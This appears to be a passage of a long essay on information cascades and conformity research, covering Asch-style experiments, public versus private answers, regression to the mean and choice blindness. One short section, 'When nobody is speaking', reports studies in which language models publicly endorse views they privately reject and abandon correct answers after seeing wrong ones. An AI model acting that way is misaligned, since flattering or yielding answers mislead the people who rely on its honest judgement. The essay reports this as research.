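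In Banerjee's model, people choose from a continuum of options, only one of which pays. Some people have no evidence, and the rest don't know whether theirs is exactly right or worthless. A near miss earns nothing, so people have no reason to adjust an earlier person's choice slightly toward their own evidence. They copy the choice exactly, and the crowd can again settle on a wrong option.

Giving one person better information can make the whole group less accurate. Suppose the first housemate is a nurse whose evidence is right 70% of the time. Even when the second housemate's evidence points the other way, hers is stronger, so he copies her, and so does everybody else. The whole house now relies on one person's evidence and is wrong 30% of the time instead of 20%. According to a 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues, judges in the ancient Sanhedrin voted from least to most senior, which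 would have limited this kind of deference.

A compromise option can also do harm by stopping people from learning from each other's choices. The 2021 survey describes a case in which private evidence is right 70% of the time and the loss from a mistake grows with the square of its size. Following the evidence then has an expected loss of 0.3, while choosing a point halfway between the options has a loss of 0.25. If the housemates could halve their meat instead of giving it up, the first housemate would halve hers whatever her evidence was, and everyone after her would learn nothing from the earlier choices and do the same.

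### Crowds that break and crowds that harden

A cascade in the basic model is easy to break, however long it has lasted. Even after a thousand people have chosen A, an observer can infer odds of only 4 to 1 in favour of A from their choices. Suppose a newspaper then reports a study that favours B and is only as reliable as one housemate's evidence. The odds fall to 2 to 1, so the next person whose own evidence favours B faces even odds and follows that evidence.

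Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to distinguish cascades from other causes of uniform behaviour. People who conform because they fear punishment or enjoy conforming, for example, will usually keep doing so after a small piece of news. Their conformity may even become more rigid as the crowd grows. This suggests testing Mara's house by showing everyone a modest new study and seeing whether anybody changes their diet.

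This test can mislead because real people may not reason as carefully as the model assumes. Suppose Mara has evidence for B and finds that all five housemates have chosen A. If she knows that the last three were copying, she gives A a probability of 2/3. But if she thinks all five decided independently, she starts from odds of 32 to 1 for A, and her own evidence only reduces them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. The 2021 survey describes models of this mistake in which people can become increasingly certain of a wrong answer as the herd gets longer. A house that ignored the new study might therefore be enforcing conformity, or its members might be mistaking copied choices for independent evidence.

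How much talking helps depends on how much evidence people share. If everyone shared all their evidence, a large enough group would eventually find the right answer. But if each person learned only the evidence of the person immediately before them, a wrong cascade could still start and last forever.

### When some people choose by taste

So far every housemate has wanted the same thing. Suppose instead that half of the earlier choosers ignored health and chose by taste, with A and B equally likely to be their favourite. Nobody can tell which choosers these were. If A is healthier, the probability that an earlier chooser picked A is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × ½, or 7/12. If B is healthier, it is 5/12. Each A choice therefore multiplies the odds that A is healthier by 7/5 instead of 2.

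| Choices so far | Odds for A if everyone uses evidence | The same, for someone with evidence for B | Odds for A if half choose by taste | The same, for someone with evidence for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 7 to 5 | 7 to 10 |
| A, A | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 49 to 25 | 49 to 50 |
| A, A, A | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 343 to 125 | 343 to 250 |

Two A choices are now not quite enough to outweigh one contrary piece of evidence, but three are. From then on, everyone who cares about health chooses A, while those who go by taste still split evenly. About three quarters of later choosers therefore pick A, and the B choices don't disturb the cascade because people can tell they came from taste.

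The mixture of tastes delays the cascade and makes it more likely to be wrong. A cascade takes about 8.4 choices to start on average, instead of 3.6, and is wrong about 27% of the time, instead of 20%. People stop using their own evidence once the odds from earlier choices pass 2 to 1. When tastes are mixed, each choice is weaker evidence, so the odds are only a little above 2 to 1 when learning stops.

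In all these calculations, the people who care about health want the same thing throughout. The crowd changes their beliefs about which diet is healthier, and their preference for lentils over beef follows from those beliefs. The Mara who trusted her housemates might still love bacon. The visitor could find out by asking what she would eat if both diets were equally healthy.

Mara might also keep her diet after learning how the house came to adopt it. Suppose she believed that five people had independently reached the same conclusion. If she learned that three of them had copied, she would have to give up that explanation, so the influence was covert by Colburn's test. But the other two still give her some reason to choose A, even against her own evidence, so she could keep the diet with much less confidence in it.

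The model assumes that underlying preferences are fixed, so it can't show that real crowds leave them unchanged. A housemate who gives up meat because of a mistaken belief about health may lose her taste for it after a year, and correcting the belief may not bring the taste back.

### Telling taste from evidence

People with opposite tastes can stop one another from learning. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, called this confounded learning. Beliefs settle at a point where nobody can learn anything from past choices, and people with the same tastes still split between the two options.

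Smith and Sørensen illustrated the problem with drivers in Texas who choose between a high road and a low road. 70% are going to Houston and 30% to Dallas. Either the high road is better for Houston and the low road for Dallas, or the reverse. If drivers knew which road was better for them, 70% would take the high road in the first case and 30% in the second, so a newcomer could tell which case was true by counting cars.

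While drivers are still unsure, they may learn nothing from the count. Suppose their private evidence makes Houston drivers 15 percentage points more likely to take the high road when it is right for them than when it isn't. Dallas drivers respond more strongly to their evidence, and for them the difference is 35 points. In the state where the high road is right for Houston drivers, they add 10.5 points (0.7 × 15) to its traffic compared with the other state, while Dallas drivers remove 10.5 points (0.3 × 35). The traffic is therefore the same in both states, so the next drivers learn nothing from it and behave in the same way.

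Smith and Sørensen showed that when private evidence varies continuously in strength, beliefs can drift towards such a point and stay there, so reaching one need not be a rare coincidence. This requires some people to have opposed preferences. In the earlier example, where half the house ignored health, choices remained informative until a cascade began.

A steady split is hard to interpret as evidence of preferences because it can have two causes. Each type of driver may have found the right road and stuck to it, in which case the split reflects where people want to go. Or everyone may still be guessing, in which case many would change roads if they learned the state.

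People also find it hard to allow for one another's tastes in much simpler situations. In *Heterogeneous Tastes and Social (Mis)Learning*, Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2023) ran two online experiments with 455 Americans. Participants chose between cash and a gift card for a business such as Starbucks or PetSmart. The card was worth either $20 or $100, and before choosing, they received a hint about its value that was right three quarters of the time. Other participants then saw a choice and estimated which hint the chooser had received.

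About half of the choosers took the card after a good hint, and almost none did after a bad one. Taking the card was therefore nearly conclusive evidence of a good hint, but observers treated it as much weaker. Refusing the card was only weak evidence of a bad hint, since there was still about a one in three chance that the hint had been good and the person just preferred cash, but observers inferred too much from it. Their errors were consistent with overestimating how many people shared their own tastes. In the second experiment, observers also saw how much the chooser liked the business, but they made much the same errors. Mara's visitor could similarly overestimate the evidence behind her diet because he loves steak and can't imagine giving it up without a strong reason.

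### Cascades in the laboratory

In 1997, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the basic model with balls and urns. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held the reverse. The experimenters picked an urn, and participants took turns privately drawing a ball and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Each ball therefore indicated the correct urn two thirds of the time, as in the house example. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier evidence made one possible.

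This shows that people often copy when the model predicts it, but they might be following a cruder rule, such as siding with the majority. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran an expanded version of the experiment with 227 people and concluded that fewer than 10% could make the necessary deductions. Payment can produce agreement too. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, also observed many cascades when they rewarded people for conforming to the group. Someone who saw only the choices couldn't tell whether a person had copied to be right or to be paid for agreeing.

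People who make the same choice for the same reason may still be using their own evidence. Economists call it a herd when everyone acts alike from some point on, and a cascade when people act regardless of their own evidence. Smith and Sørensen showed in a 1996 draft of their paper that herds can form without cascades. If private evidence varies in strength, each person in a long line may agree with the others but would have chosen differently if her own evidence had been strong enough.

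*Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Çelen and Kariv, 2004) describes an experiment that can tell the two apart. Each participant had a private number between −10 and 10 and had to guess whether the sum of everyone's numbers was positive. Before seeing their own number, participants stated the cutoff above which they would guess "positive". Someone who chose −10 would guess "positive" whatever number she saw, so she was in a cascade. Someone who chose −6 would usually go along with a crowd that guessed "positive", but a number such as −8 would change her mind. Both might give the same answer in a round, so only their cutoffs would distinguish them. The visitor could similarly ask Mara how strong the evidence would have to be before she ate meat again.

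In experiments, people copy others less than they should if they only want to be right. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments. When following others against their own evidence would have been the better choice, participants usually didn't do it. On average they went against their evidence only if the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, when anything better than even odds should have been enough. The third housemate in the worked example faces odds of exactly 2 to 1, so the average participant would have been on the borderline. These results make it hard to explain conformity in general by saying that people trust others' judgement too much, though guessing about urns among strangers is very different from eating with friends.

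Being watched can also make people more independent. In an experiment by Christoph March, some participants knew that later ones would see their choices and learn from them, while others knew that nobody would. When the financial reason to follow the crowd was fairly weak, those whose choices were visible were less likely to follow it against their own evidence. March attributes this to altruism, since people who follow their own evidence give later participants something to learn from. So even if Mara behaves differently when her housemates are home, she isn't necessarily seeking their approval.

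### The reflection problem

Outside the laboratory, the visitor can't see anyone's private evidence and may know only that people who live together eat alike. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski explained why this similarity alone doesn't show that people influence one another. He called this the reflection problem and compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Someone who didn't understand mirrors couldn't tell whether the image caused the person's movements or reflected them.

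Contagious enthusiasm and good cooking can produce exactly the same liking for lentils. Suppose each person in Mara's house has a score for how much lentil cooking she grew up with, and the average score is 3. If enthusiasm is contagious, each person's liking might equal her own score plus half the average liking in the house. The average liking must then be 6, because 6 equals 3 plus half of 6, so each person's liking is her own score plus 3. Suppose instead that nobody catches anyone's enthusiasm, but housemates who grew up with lentils cook them well, so each person's liking equals her own score plus the average score in the house. This is also her own score plus 3.

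Residents of the two houses would give identical answers to any survey of upbringing and liking. Comparing many such houses wouldn't help, because the average liking would always be twice the average score. In a third house, the residents don't influence each other, and the extra 3 points come from an excellent Lebanese grocer downstairs.

People also choose whom to live with. If Mara's housemates advertised for someone who liked vegetables, much of the similarity may have existed before she arrived. Similarly, Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024) point out in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* that someone with unusual tastes may look like a rebel even if she ignores what others choose.

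Uniform behaviour doesn't even show that people want to be alike. Smaldino and Epstein (2014), in *Social Conformity Despite Individual Preferences for Distinctiveness*, modelled people who all want to be a fixed number of standard deviations above the group's average. A standard deviation measures how spread out a group is, so in an office full of black suits, a dark grey one is enough to stand out. At each step, everyone moves a fraction *k* of the way towards their ideal position. If they all want the same degree of distinctiveness, the spread shrinks by that fraction each time:

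spread at the next step = (1 − *k*) × spread now

With *k* at 0.01, only about 37% of the original spread remains after 100 steps. The group approaches uniformity even though every member is trying to be different. This result depends on measuring distinctiveness relative to the group. Differences can persist or grow if people's wishes differ enough, or if people also want to keep some absolute distance from the average.

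Researchers need more than data from a single point in time to solve the reflection problem. A record of what everyone liked before they met would show how similar they already were. Assigning housemates at random would prevent like-minded people from choosing one another, but a housemate's upbringing and her enthusiasm could each still affect the others. To separate the two effects, something has to change one person's enthusiasm without changing her upbringing. If a housemate went off lentils after getting food poisoning from a restaurant's lentil curry, and the others then began to like lentils less, that would be evidence of influence. The evidence would be better if somebody else did the cooking, because the others might otherwise like lentils less only because she was cooking them less well.

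### Measuring the preference first

Dvorak and Fischbacher designed an experiment to meet these requirements. They had 174 students in Konstanz choose between pairs of paintings and between pairs of answers to quiz questions. For each task, the students made 50 choices alone and then 10 more after seeing what five others had chosen. Those five had also chosen alone, so the students could not influence them. The students later received a postcard of one of the paintings they had picked, which gave them a small reason to choose what they liked.

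The researchers estimated each preference from related choices rather than asking about the same pair twice, because people might repeat their first answer to be consistent. If a student rated painting C 0.5 better than A, and B 0.5 better than C, the researchers halved the total of 1 to get a preference of 0.5 for B over A. If a comparison through a fourth painting gave 0.3, they averaged the two estimates to get 0.4. This method assumes that the student's preferences are transitive, so it would work badly for someone who preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

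They then fitted a model in which the probability of choosing an option *j* is proportional to

exp(*λv*ⱼ) × *s*ⱼ^*f*

Here *v*ⱼ is how much the person likes option *j*, and *s*ⱼ is the share of people she expects to choose it. The number *λ* measures how strongly her own preference affects her choice, and *f* measures how strongly the expected share does. If *f* is zero, she ignores other people. If *f* is greater than 1, she copies majorities more than proportionally, which the researchers count as conformity.

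The average *f* was 2.61 for quiz questions and 1.22 for paintings. On these estimates, if a student has no preference of her own and expects two thirds of people to choose A, the odds that she chooses A are about 6 to 1 in the quiz and 2.3 to 1 for a painting. The quiz result is clearly conformist, but the estimate for paintings is uncertain enough that the true average could be below 1. Students' own preferences had more influence on their choices for paintings (*λ* = 5.09) than in the quiz (*λ* = 2.89). A model with both preferences and social influence predicted choices best, followed by preferences alone and then social influence alone.

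Some students knew that an outsider would see their choice alongside the other five people's and pick one of the six to gain or lose €10. With paintings, the threat of losing money made students conform more, and the prospect of gaining it made them conform less. Neither affected conformity in the quiz, which fits the idea that students followed others there because they took the others' answers as evidence. The effect on paintings needn't have involved a wish for approval, because someone who makes the same choice as five others is less likely to be picked to lose €10.

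The experiment comes closer than the urn studies to separating a person's own preference from the influence of a crowd, because it measures both in the same people. But it treats the preference as fixed and records only what students chose while they could see the others' choices. It doesn't show whether a student who picked the popular painting had come to like it by the time the postcard arrived.

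## Conformity experiments that compare public and private answers

Psychologists have three main ways to test whether someone who goes along with a group has really changed their mind. They can ask again in private, ask again long after the group has gone, or pay for correct answers and see whether the person still agrees with the group.

### Asch's lines

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated each student with seven to nine other people and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were secretly working for the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 trials they agreed on a wrong answer, and the student heard nearly all of them give it before his own turn. The 123 students tested this way made errors 36.8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for 37 other students who wrote down their judgements without hearing anyone else's.

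Those students still gave the right answer nearly two times in three. About a quarter of them never went along with the confederates, and only six went along every time. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the psychologist Richard Griggs examined 20 textbooks and found that 16 mentioned the 75% of students who went along at least once, but none mentioned the 95% who defied the group at least once.

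Later results have been similar. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) cites an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications, most of them with male students in the United States, and more recent rates of 25% in Japan and 35% in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

Asch also interviewed the students, and those who had gone along with the group gave different reasons. Some had seen the right answer but didn't want to look odd. Others had decided that something was wrong with their eyes. A few suspected that the rest were just copying the first person to speak, as in an information cascade. That suspicion gave independent students a reason to hold out, but some who conformed offered it as an excuse. When Asch later showed students lines they had misjudged, they judged them correctly, and a few could hardly believe their earlier answers. So the group had probably not changed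 how the lines looked to most of them. But Asch had already explained the trick by then, so we can't tell how long their errors would have lasted if he hadn't.

To test the effect of speaking aloud, Asch ran a version in which the student arrived "late" and wrote his answers down while the confederates went on speaking theirs. The 14 students made errors 12.5% of the time, about a third of the original rate. Taken at face value, roughly two thirds of the original errors were compliance. The rest look like acceptance, since people who heard nobody else made almost no errors. When the confederates chose the line that was furthest off, most students who erred in public chose it too, but nobody who wrote his answers did. In private, students seem to have accepted the group's answer only when it was fairly close. Their privacy was incomplete, however, because all but one of the 14 assumed that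 the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's.

Other researchers have also found that people conform less in private. In a 1955 study by Deutsch and Gerard, conformity was 16% lower among people who answered anonymously than among people who answered face to face. In a 1990 study by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, people sided with the group on 58% of trials in public and 33% in private. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues summarize these results in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (2018) and point out two weaknesses. Each study compared different people in public and in private, so part of the difference could come from who was in each group. Also, someone who writes their answers while everyone else speaks may feel like an outsider and resist the group on purpose, which would make private conformity look smaller than it is.

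### The same person in public and in private

Sowden and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid both problems. They tested 21 women at King's College London, each with three female confederates, and told the participants that the study was about how preparing to speak or type affects perception. On each trial, everyone saw a square in some shade of grey and gave the number that matched it on a scale from 0 to 100. The participant always answered last, and her own laptop showed her whether to say her number or type it. The confederates sometimes had to type as well, so that typing didn't make her stand out.

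On some trials the confederates said numbers close to the right one. On twice as many trials, they all said numbers about 15 too high or 15 too low. The researchers measured how far each participant's answer was from the true shade, counting errors towards the confederates' numbers as positive.

| How she answered | Average error when the confederates were right | Average error when they were wrong | Effect of the group |
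|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, so the others couldn't know | 0.57 | 2.10 | 1.53 |
| Spoken | −0.26 | 4.07 | 4.33 |

The researchers count the 1.53 points that remained when participants typed their answers as acceptance, and the further 2.80 points added by speaking aloud as compliance. Participants moved about a tenth of the way towards the confederates in private and nearly three tenths in public. Both effects were statistically reliable, but the study was too small to establish that compliance was larger than acceptance. When only two confederates spoke, the public effect fell from 4.33 points to 3.27.

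These results suggest that a person can comply and accept at once, which makes it harder to sort people into types. If Mara tells the visitor that meat disgusts her, she might privately like it a little less than she used to and be exaggerating the change.

The subtraction assumes that an audience affects answers only by making people want to fit in. But March found that being watched can also make people more independent. If that happened here, the extra independence offset some of the compliance, so compliance was larger than 2.80 points.

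### Payment for accuracy

People who agree with a group only for approval should do so less when they lose money by it. Franzen and Mader tested this with 210 people at the University of Bern. They repeated Asch's task with five confederates, who gave wrong answers on six of ten trials. About half of the participants received a Swiss franc for every correct answer. Participants who weren't paid for correct answers made errors on 33% of the six trials, close to Asch's figure, compared with 25% for those who were.

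Franzen and Mader review earlier studies, which had produced mixed results on how rewards affect conformity. In 1996 Robert Baron and colleagues gave 90 people eyewitness tasks, such as picking a man out of a line-up, alongside two confederates who gave wrong answers. The chance of winning $20 cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. Bhanot and Williamson paid 391 people online up to $3 for each correct answer to trivia questions and displayed the most popular answer beside each question. Payment made people agree with the majority more. Fujita and Mori found that individual rewards eliminated conformity, but they had only ten people in that condition, and some participants may have seen through the experiment.

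Most of these results make sense if money makes people care more about being right. Someone who wants to be right should trust her own eyes on an easy question but give more weight to others' answers on a hard one. Payment can therefore reduce compliance and increase acceptance. If people follow the group more when they have money at stake, they are probably treating its answer as evidence, especially when they are alone at a computer with nobody to please.

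A small drop, like the one in Bern, is harder to interpret. A student who hated contradicting the group could have avoided it on all six trials by giving up six francs, about the price of a coffee and a pastry. The remaining 25% error rate may therefore still include a good deal of compliance.

Researchers can't pay people for correct answers to questions of taste, because there are none. The nearest equivalent is to give people what they choose, as Dvorak and Fischbacher did with their postcards. A researcher could let Mara order dinner by phone from her bedroom and require her to eat what she orders.

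### Opinions and tastes

Franzen and Mader's participants also answered five political questions aloud, with all the confederates giving the same answer. When the confederates said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said so too, compared with 29% when the confederates said they shouldn't. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

The 38-point gap and the 33% error rate for lines measure different things, though Franzen and Mader consider them remarkably close. People who judge the lines alone make almost no errors, so the 33% is the effect of pressure in one direction. The 38 points are the difference between people under pressure to say yes and people under pressure to say no. If the pressure was equally strong both ways, each group moved only about 19 points from what its members would have said alone. This can't be checked because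 nobody answered alone. The whole gap could be compliance, since nobody answered again in private.

In an older experiment, which Franzen and Mader also describe, Richard Crutchfield asked people whether a society may properly suspend free speech when it feels threatened. He reported in 1955 that 19% of those who answered without group pressure agreed. Under group pressure, 58% agreed, even though their answers were anonymous.

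Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, chose an issue their participants cared about. In 2011 Pennsylvania State University had fired its revered football coach, Joe Paterno, during a scandal over child abuse by a former assistant coach. Two years later, the researchers asked 34 students whether the university should have fired him. Two to four confederates then argued the opposite view with each student for at least half an hour, after which the student voted by secret ballot. Another 24 students only read the arguments. On the ballot, 38% of the students who had a discussion changed sides, compared with 8% of those who only read.

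The researchers also used videos of the discussions to see who had changed sides aloud. A third of the students changed sides both aloud and on the ballot, 10% only aloud, 10% only on the ballot, and 47% not at all. These percentages appear to be based on 30 students rather than 34, so each 10% is three people.

The three who changed only on the ballot came round to the group's view but didn't say so, which is the opposite of complying. One of them told the experimenter that he agreed with the others but refused to admit it to them. The visitor could meet a similar Mara, who now prefers lentils but still orders bacon at the café so that nobody can say the house influenced her. A person's private answer is therefore not always closer than her public one to what she thought before she met the group.

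Mallinson and Hatemi interpret a change of opinion both aloud and on the ballot as a sign that the student wanted both to be right and to be liked. But a student persuaded by a good argument would also have changed both answers. The gap between 38% and 8% doesn't isolate social pressure either, because a live opponent, unlike a sheet of paper, can answer objections. The gap is also statistically fragile. When the researchers left out the 16 students who took part in a pilot without random assignment, the p-value rose to 0.10, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

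Kim, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes*, studied a low-stakes preference by asking sixty students in Seoul how much they liked abstract images. Each student believed they had two partners, one ranked above them and one below, based on scores at estimating short periods of time and judging which of two patches had more dots. After rating an image, the student saw whether one of the partners liked it, learned whether the partners would see the student's next rating, and then rated the image again.

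When the higher-ranked partner disagreed with them, students switched between liking and disliking the image 41% of the time in public and 20% in private. When the lower-ranked partner disagreed, they switched 12% of the time in public and 10% in private. Students didn't know whether a rating would be public until they had seen the partner's opinion, so that opinion was equally likely to change their minds in both conditions. The extra switching in public is therefore good evidence of compliance. Students also had a reason to please the higher-ranked partner, who they thought would later decide how much money to share with them.

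The private switching is harder to explain. People who rate an image twice sometimes change their minds anyway, which may explain much of the 10%. But students switched twice as often for the higher-ranked partner, and skill at comparing patches of dots is little evidence of good taste in pictures. The students may have wanted to resemble someone of higher standing, a motive close to what Kelman called identification. Or they may not have fully believed the promise of privacy.

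### Whether the change lasts

Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the opinions of other people*, tested how long a change of this kind lasts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, Chinese students rated the attractiveness of 280 women's faces on an eight-point scale. After each rating, they saw what they took to be the average rating of 200 other students. Three-quarters of the time, this average was one to three points higher or lower than their own rating. The students rated the faces again after one day, three days, a week or three months. Their ratings had moved towards the supposed average after one and three days, but the researchers found no such effect after a week or three months.

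The students weren't facing the group when they came back, so they probably weren't just being polite. They seem to have changed their minds and then changed them back, perhaps because they had forgotten what the others thought, since few people could remember 280 averages for a week. One number about a stranger's face is a much weaker influence than a year of shared dinners, so we can't infer much from the three days about how long Mara's aversion would last if it came from her housemates.

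Some effects of groups last longer. *The neuroscience of social conformity* (Stallen and Sanfey, 2015) describes an experiment by Edelson and colleagues in which people answered questions about a documentary after hearing other viewers' false recollections. A week later, the experimenters told participants that the answers they had heard were random, but they still tended to repeat the errors. This change was both private and lasting. Yet such a false memory doesn't seem more a person's own than an opinion that fades in three days, since it persists even after the person learns that its only basis was unreliable.

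### How chance can look like conformity

Experiments in which people rate something twice can appear to show conformity when there isn't any. Suppose Mara likes all her housemates' soups about equally and would rate each one 5 on a scale of 1 to 8 on an average day. She rates some of them 7 because she is hungry and others 3 because she has just had lunch. A researcher then shows her a made-up group average for each soup, three points away from her rating. Because the averages must fall within the scale, they are 4 for the soups she rated 7 and 6 for the soups she rated 3. If she rates the soups again on an average day, she will give each about 5, so her ratings will move toward the group averages even if she ignores them.

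When Mara rates the soups again a week later, her hunger is unrelated to how hungry she was the first time, so both sets of soups get about 5. Her ratings of 7 have fallen by two points and her ratings of 3 have risen by two. Both changes are towards the group's ratings, and they would happen even if she ignored the group. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When a measurement is extreme partly by chance, the next one tends to be closer to the average.

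Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, warned that regression to the mean could mislead researchers who study conformity, and cited a well-known 2009 experiment on faces by Vasily Klucharev and colleagues as an example. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, used a control group to check experiments of this kind. They confirmed that regression was part of the apparent effect but also found a real social influence.

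Another solution is to compare only items that started with the same rating. If Mara gave two soups a 5 and then saw an average of 8 for one and 2 for the other, regression should affect both in the same way, so a consistent gap between her later ratings would have to come from the averages. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* uses this method. Huang, Kendrick and Yu also controlled for regression in their study of faces. Regression can't explain the differences Kim and colleagues found either, because it should have affected ratings equally regardless of which partner disagreed and whether anyone would see the ratings.

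### What brain scans add

Stallen and Sanfey review several attempts to use brain scans, rather than people's answers, to tell whether they have changed their minds. In 2005 Gregory Berns and colleagues scanned people as they mentally rotated abstract shapes and saw other people's wrong answers. When participants went along with those answers, activity changed in visual and parietal areas involved in the rotation. The researchers saw no such change in frontal areas associated with decisions, and concluded that the group had altered what participants perceived.

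Klucharev and colleagues scanned people's brains as they rated faces and learned how a group had rated the same faces. When the group disagreed with a participant, activity rose in a medial frontal area that responds to conflict and fell in the nucleus accumbens, which is associated with expecting a reward. The size of these changes predicted whether participants would move their ratings towards the group's. In a 2011 study by Jamil Zaki and colleagues, brain areas associated with how much a person values something responded more strongly to things that other people had supposedly liked.

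Stallen and Sanfey think findings like these can help distinguish real changes in preference from compliance. But it is risky to infer a mental process from an active brain region. Even if valuing something reliably activates a region, we need to know how often that region is active for other reasons. Suppose it responds in 80% of cases where someone's liking has changed and in 40% of cases where it hasn't. If we initially thought a real change was as likely as not, seeing the activity should make us only two-thirds confident that one occurred.

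Stallen and Sanfey acknowledge this problem, noting that the medial frontal signal might reflect rethinking an opinion, feeling bad about disagreeing, thinking about other people's minds, or surprise. Activity in a reward area might mean that a participant likes a face more or enjoys looking at something popular. In the rotation experiment, people who trusted the others might have examined the shapes less carefully, which could change activity in visual areas without changing what they saw.

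Better methods can narrow the possibilities. Zaki and colleagues gave the same participants a separate task to help identify what these brain areas were doing. Klucharev's team later used magnetic stimulation to temporarily reduce activity in the medial frontal area, and participants conformed less. This is good evidence that the area helps cause conformity, but it doesn't show how. People might conform less because they no longer mind disagreeing, or because they have stopped learning from others. Even if scans could detect private preferences perfectly, a scan of Mara, who was deceived, would still show a real aversion to ham.

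### When nobody is speaking

YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, found that language models publicly went along with norms they privately opposed 64% to 94% of the time. But YS had assigned the models those private views and told them that they wanted to fit in. By contrast, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found that when three models in a group of ten kept asserting a falsehood, the others gave it as their private answer in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%.

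Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, found that most of the apparent conformity in six small models remained when the wrong answer was not attributed to anyone. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers after seeing an unattributed wrong answer several times, and 79.4% when it was attributed to a panel of experts. When only asked to check their answers, they abandoned 10.3%.

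Sowden and colleagues had no such control. Their participants might hear numbers around 65 three times before judging a shade of 50, which could have pulled their typed answers upwards even if a machine had picked the numbers at random. If so, part of the measured acceptance had nothing to do with trusting other people. Mere exposure may also explain why Edelson's participants kept repeating false recollections after learning that those recollections were random.

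### Pressure that leaves a private preference

Comparing public and private answers works best when pressure affects only what people say. But some of Asch's students responded to the pressure by trying to see what the group saw, including one who tried to shrink a line in his mind. Most of these attempts failed because the length of a line is hard to reinterpret. A taste for bacon may be easier to change. Someone afraid of being the odd one out can dwell on the grease and the smell until she really doesn't want it. Her private answer would then look like acceptance, although she began with a wish for approval and never took anyone's opinion as evidence.

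Pettigrew's ornament owner, whose family punished her for wanting things, would pass all the tests. She would still give the ornament away decades after the last punishment, with nobody watching, as would a woman who had grown up in a generous family and learned to enjoy giving.

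## Experiments that plant a preference

In most conformity experiments, researchers have to infer where a person's final answer came from. In other experiments, they know the source because they supply a choice, an opinion or a price that the person didn't arrive at herself. They then check whether she can tell.

### Choosing one face and defending another

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. On three trials per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the count includes everyone who afterwards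 claimed to have noticed something. They noticed no more often when the two women looked very different. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

Raters who didn't know which faces had been swapped found the explanations for those faces just as emotional, detailed and confident as the others. Some people praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so it can't have been the reason for their choice. A few explanations fitted only the original choice. For example, one man holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile. So if the visitor asks Mara why she prefers lentils, a fluent and sincere answer is weak evidence about where the preference came from, and he might learn more if she gives a reason that doesn't fit lentils.

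People can accept a photograph without preferring the woman in it, though, and most have little at stake in a stranger's looks. The same research group therefore studied opinions next.

### Opinions that change sides

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a park rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a clipboard. When they turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a glued slip of paper had come away and exposed reworded statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight terrorism now seemed to have agreed that they should. Each participant faced two of these reversals. Participants caught a little under half of the reversals overall, and 69% of participants missed at least one.

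People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at catching the reversals. Strong feelings about the particular statement did help, but people still missed 31% of the reversals when they had originally marked the very end of the scale.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried a similar trick on voters shortly before the 2010 Swedish election. Participants marked how they intended to vote on a line from left to right, then answered 12 questions on which the two coalitions disagreed. Meanwhile, the experimenter filled in a second sheet that favoured the other side and stuck it over the first. On average he altered 6.8 answers and asked about four of them, and participants corrected 22% of those. He and the participants then added up the answers. For 92% of participants, the total favoured the side they had not initially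 favoured, and all of these participants accepted it as their own.

Participants then marked their voting intention again. On a 100-point scale, it had moved an average of 15.9 points towards the false total. Among 47 people whose answers the experimenter had left alone, it moved an average of 1.7 points towards the true total. The researchers concluded that 48% of the voters were open to changing coalition, but this figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, and 6% who began undecided and picked a side. Only 29% left the side they had started on; 10% switched to the opposing coalition and 19% became undecided. The researchers measured intentions within minutes of the trick and then explained it, so the results don't show how anybody would have voted.

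These voters may have reasoned sensibly. Few people know whether their views on gasoline tax, sick pay and nuclear power place them on the left or the right overall. If a sheet that appears to be in a voter's own hand favours the left, she has either leaned left without realizing it or made several large mistakes on a simple form, and the first may seem more likely. She treats her past answers as evidence, much as the trusting Mara treats her housemates' diets. But the evidence is false, so she is also like the deceived Mara, who drew a sensible conclusion from a lie.

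### How long a planted opinion lasts

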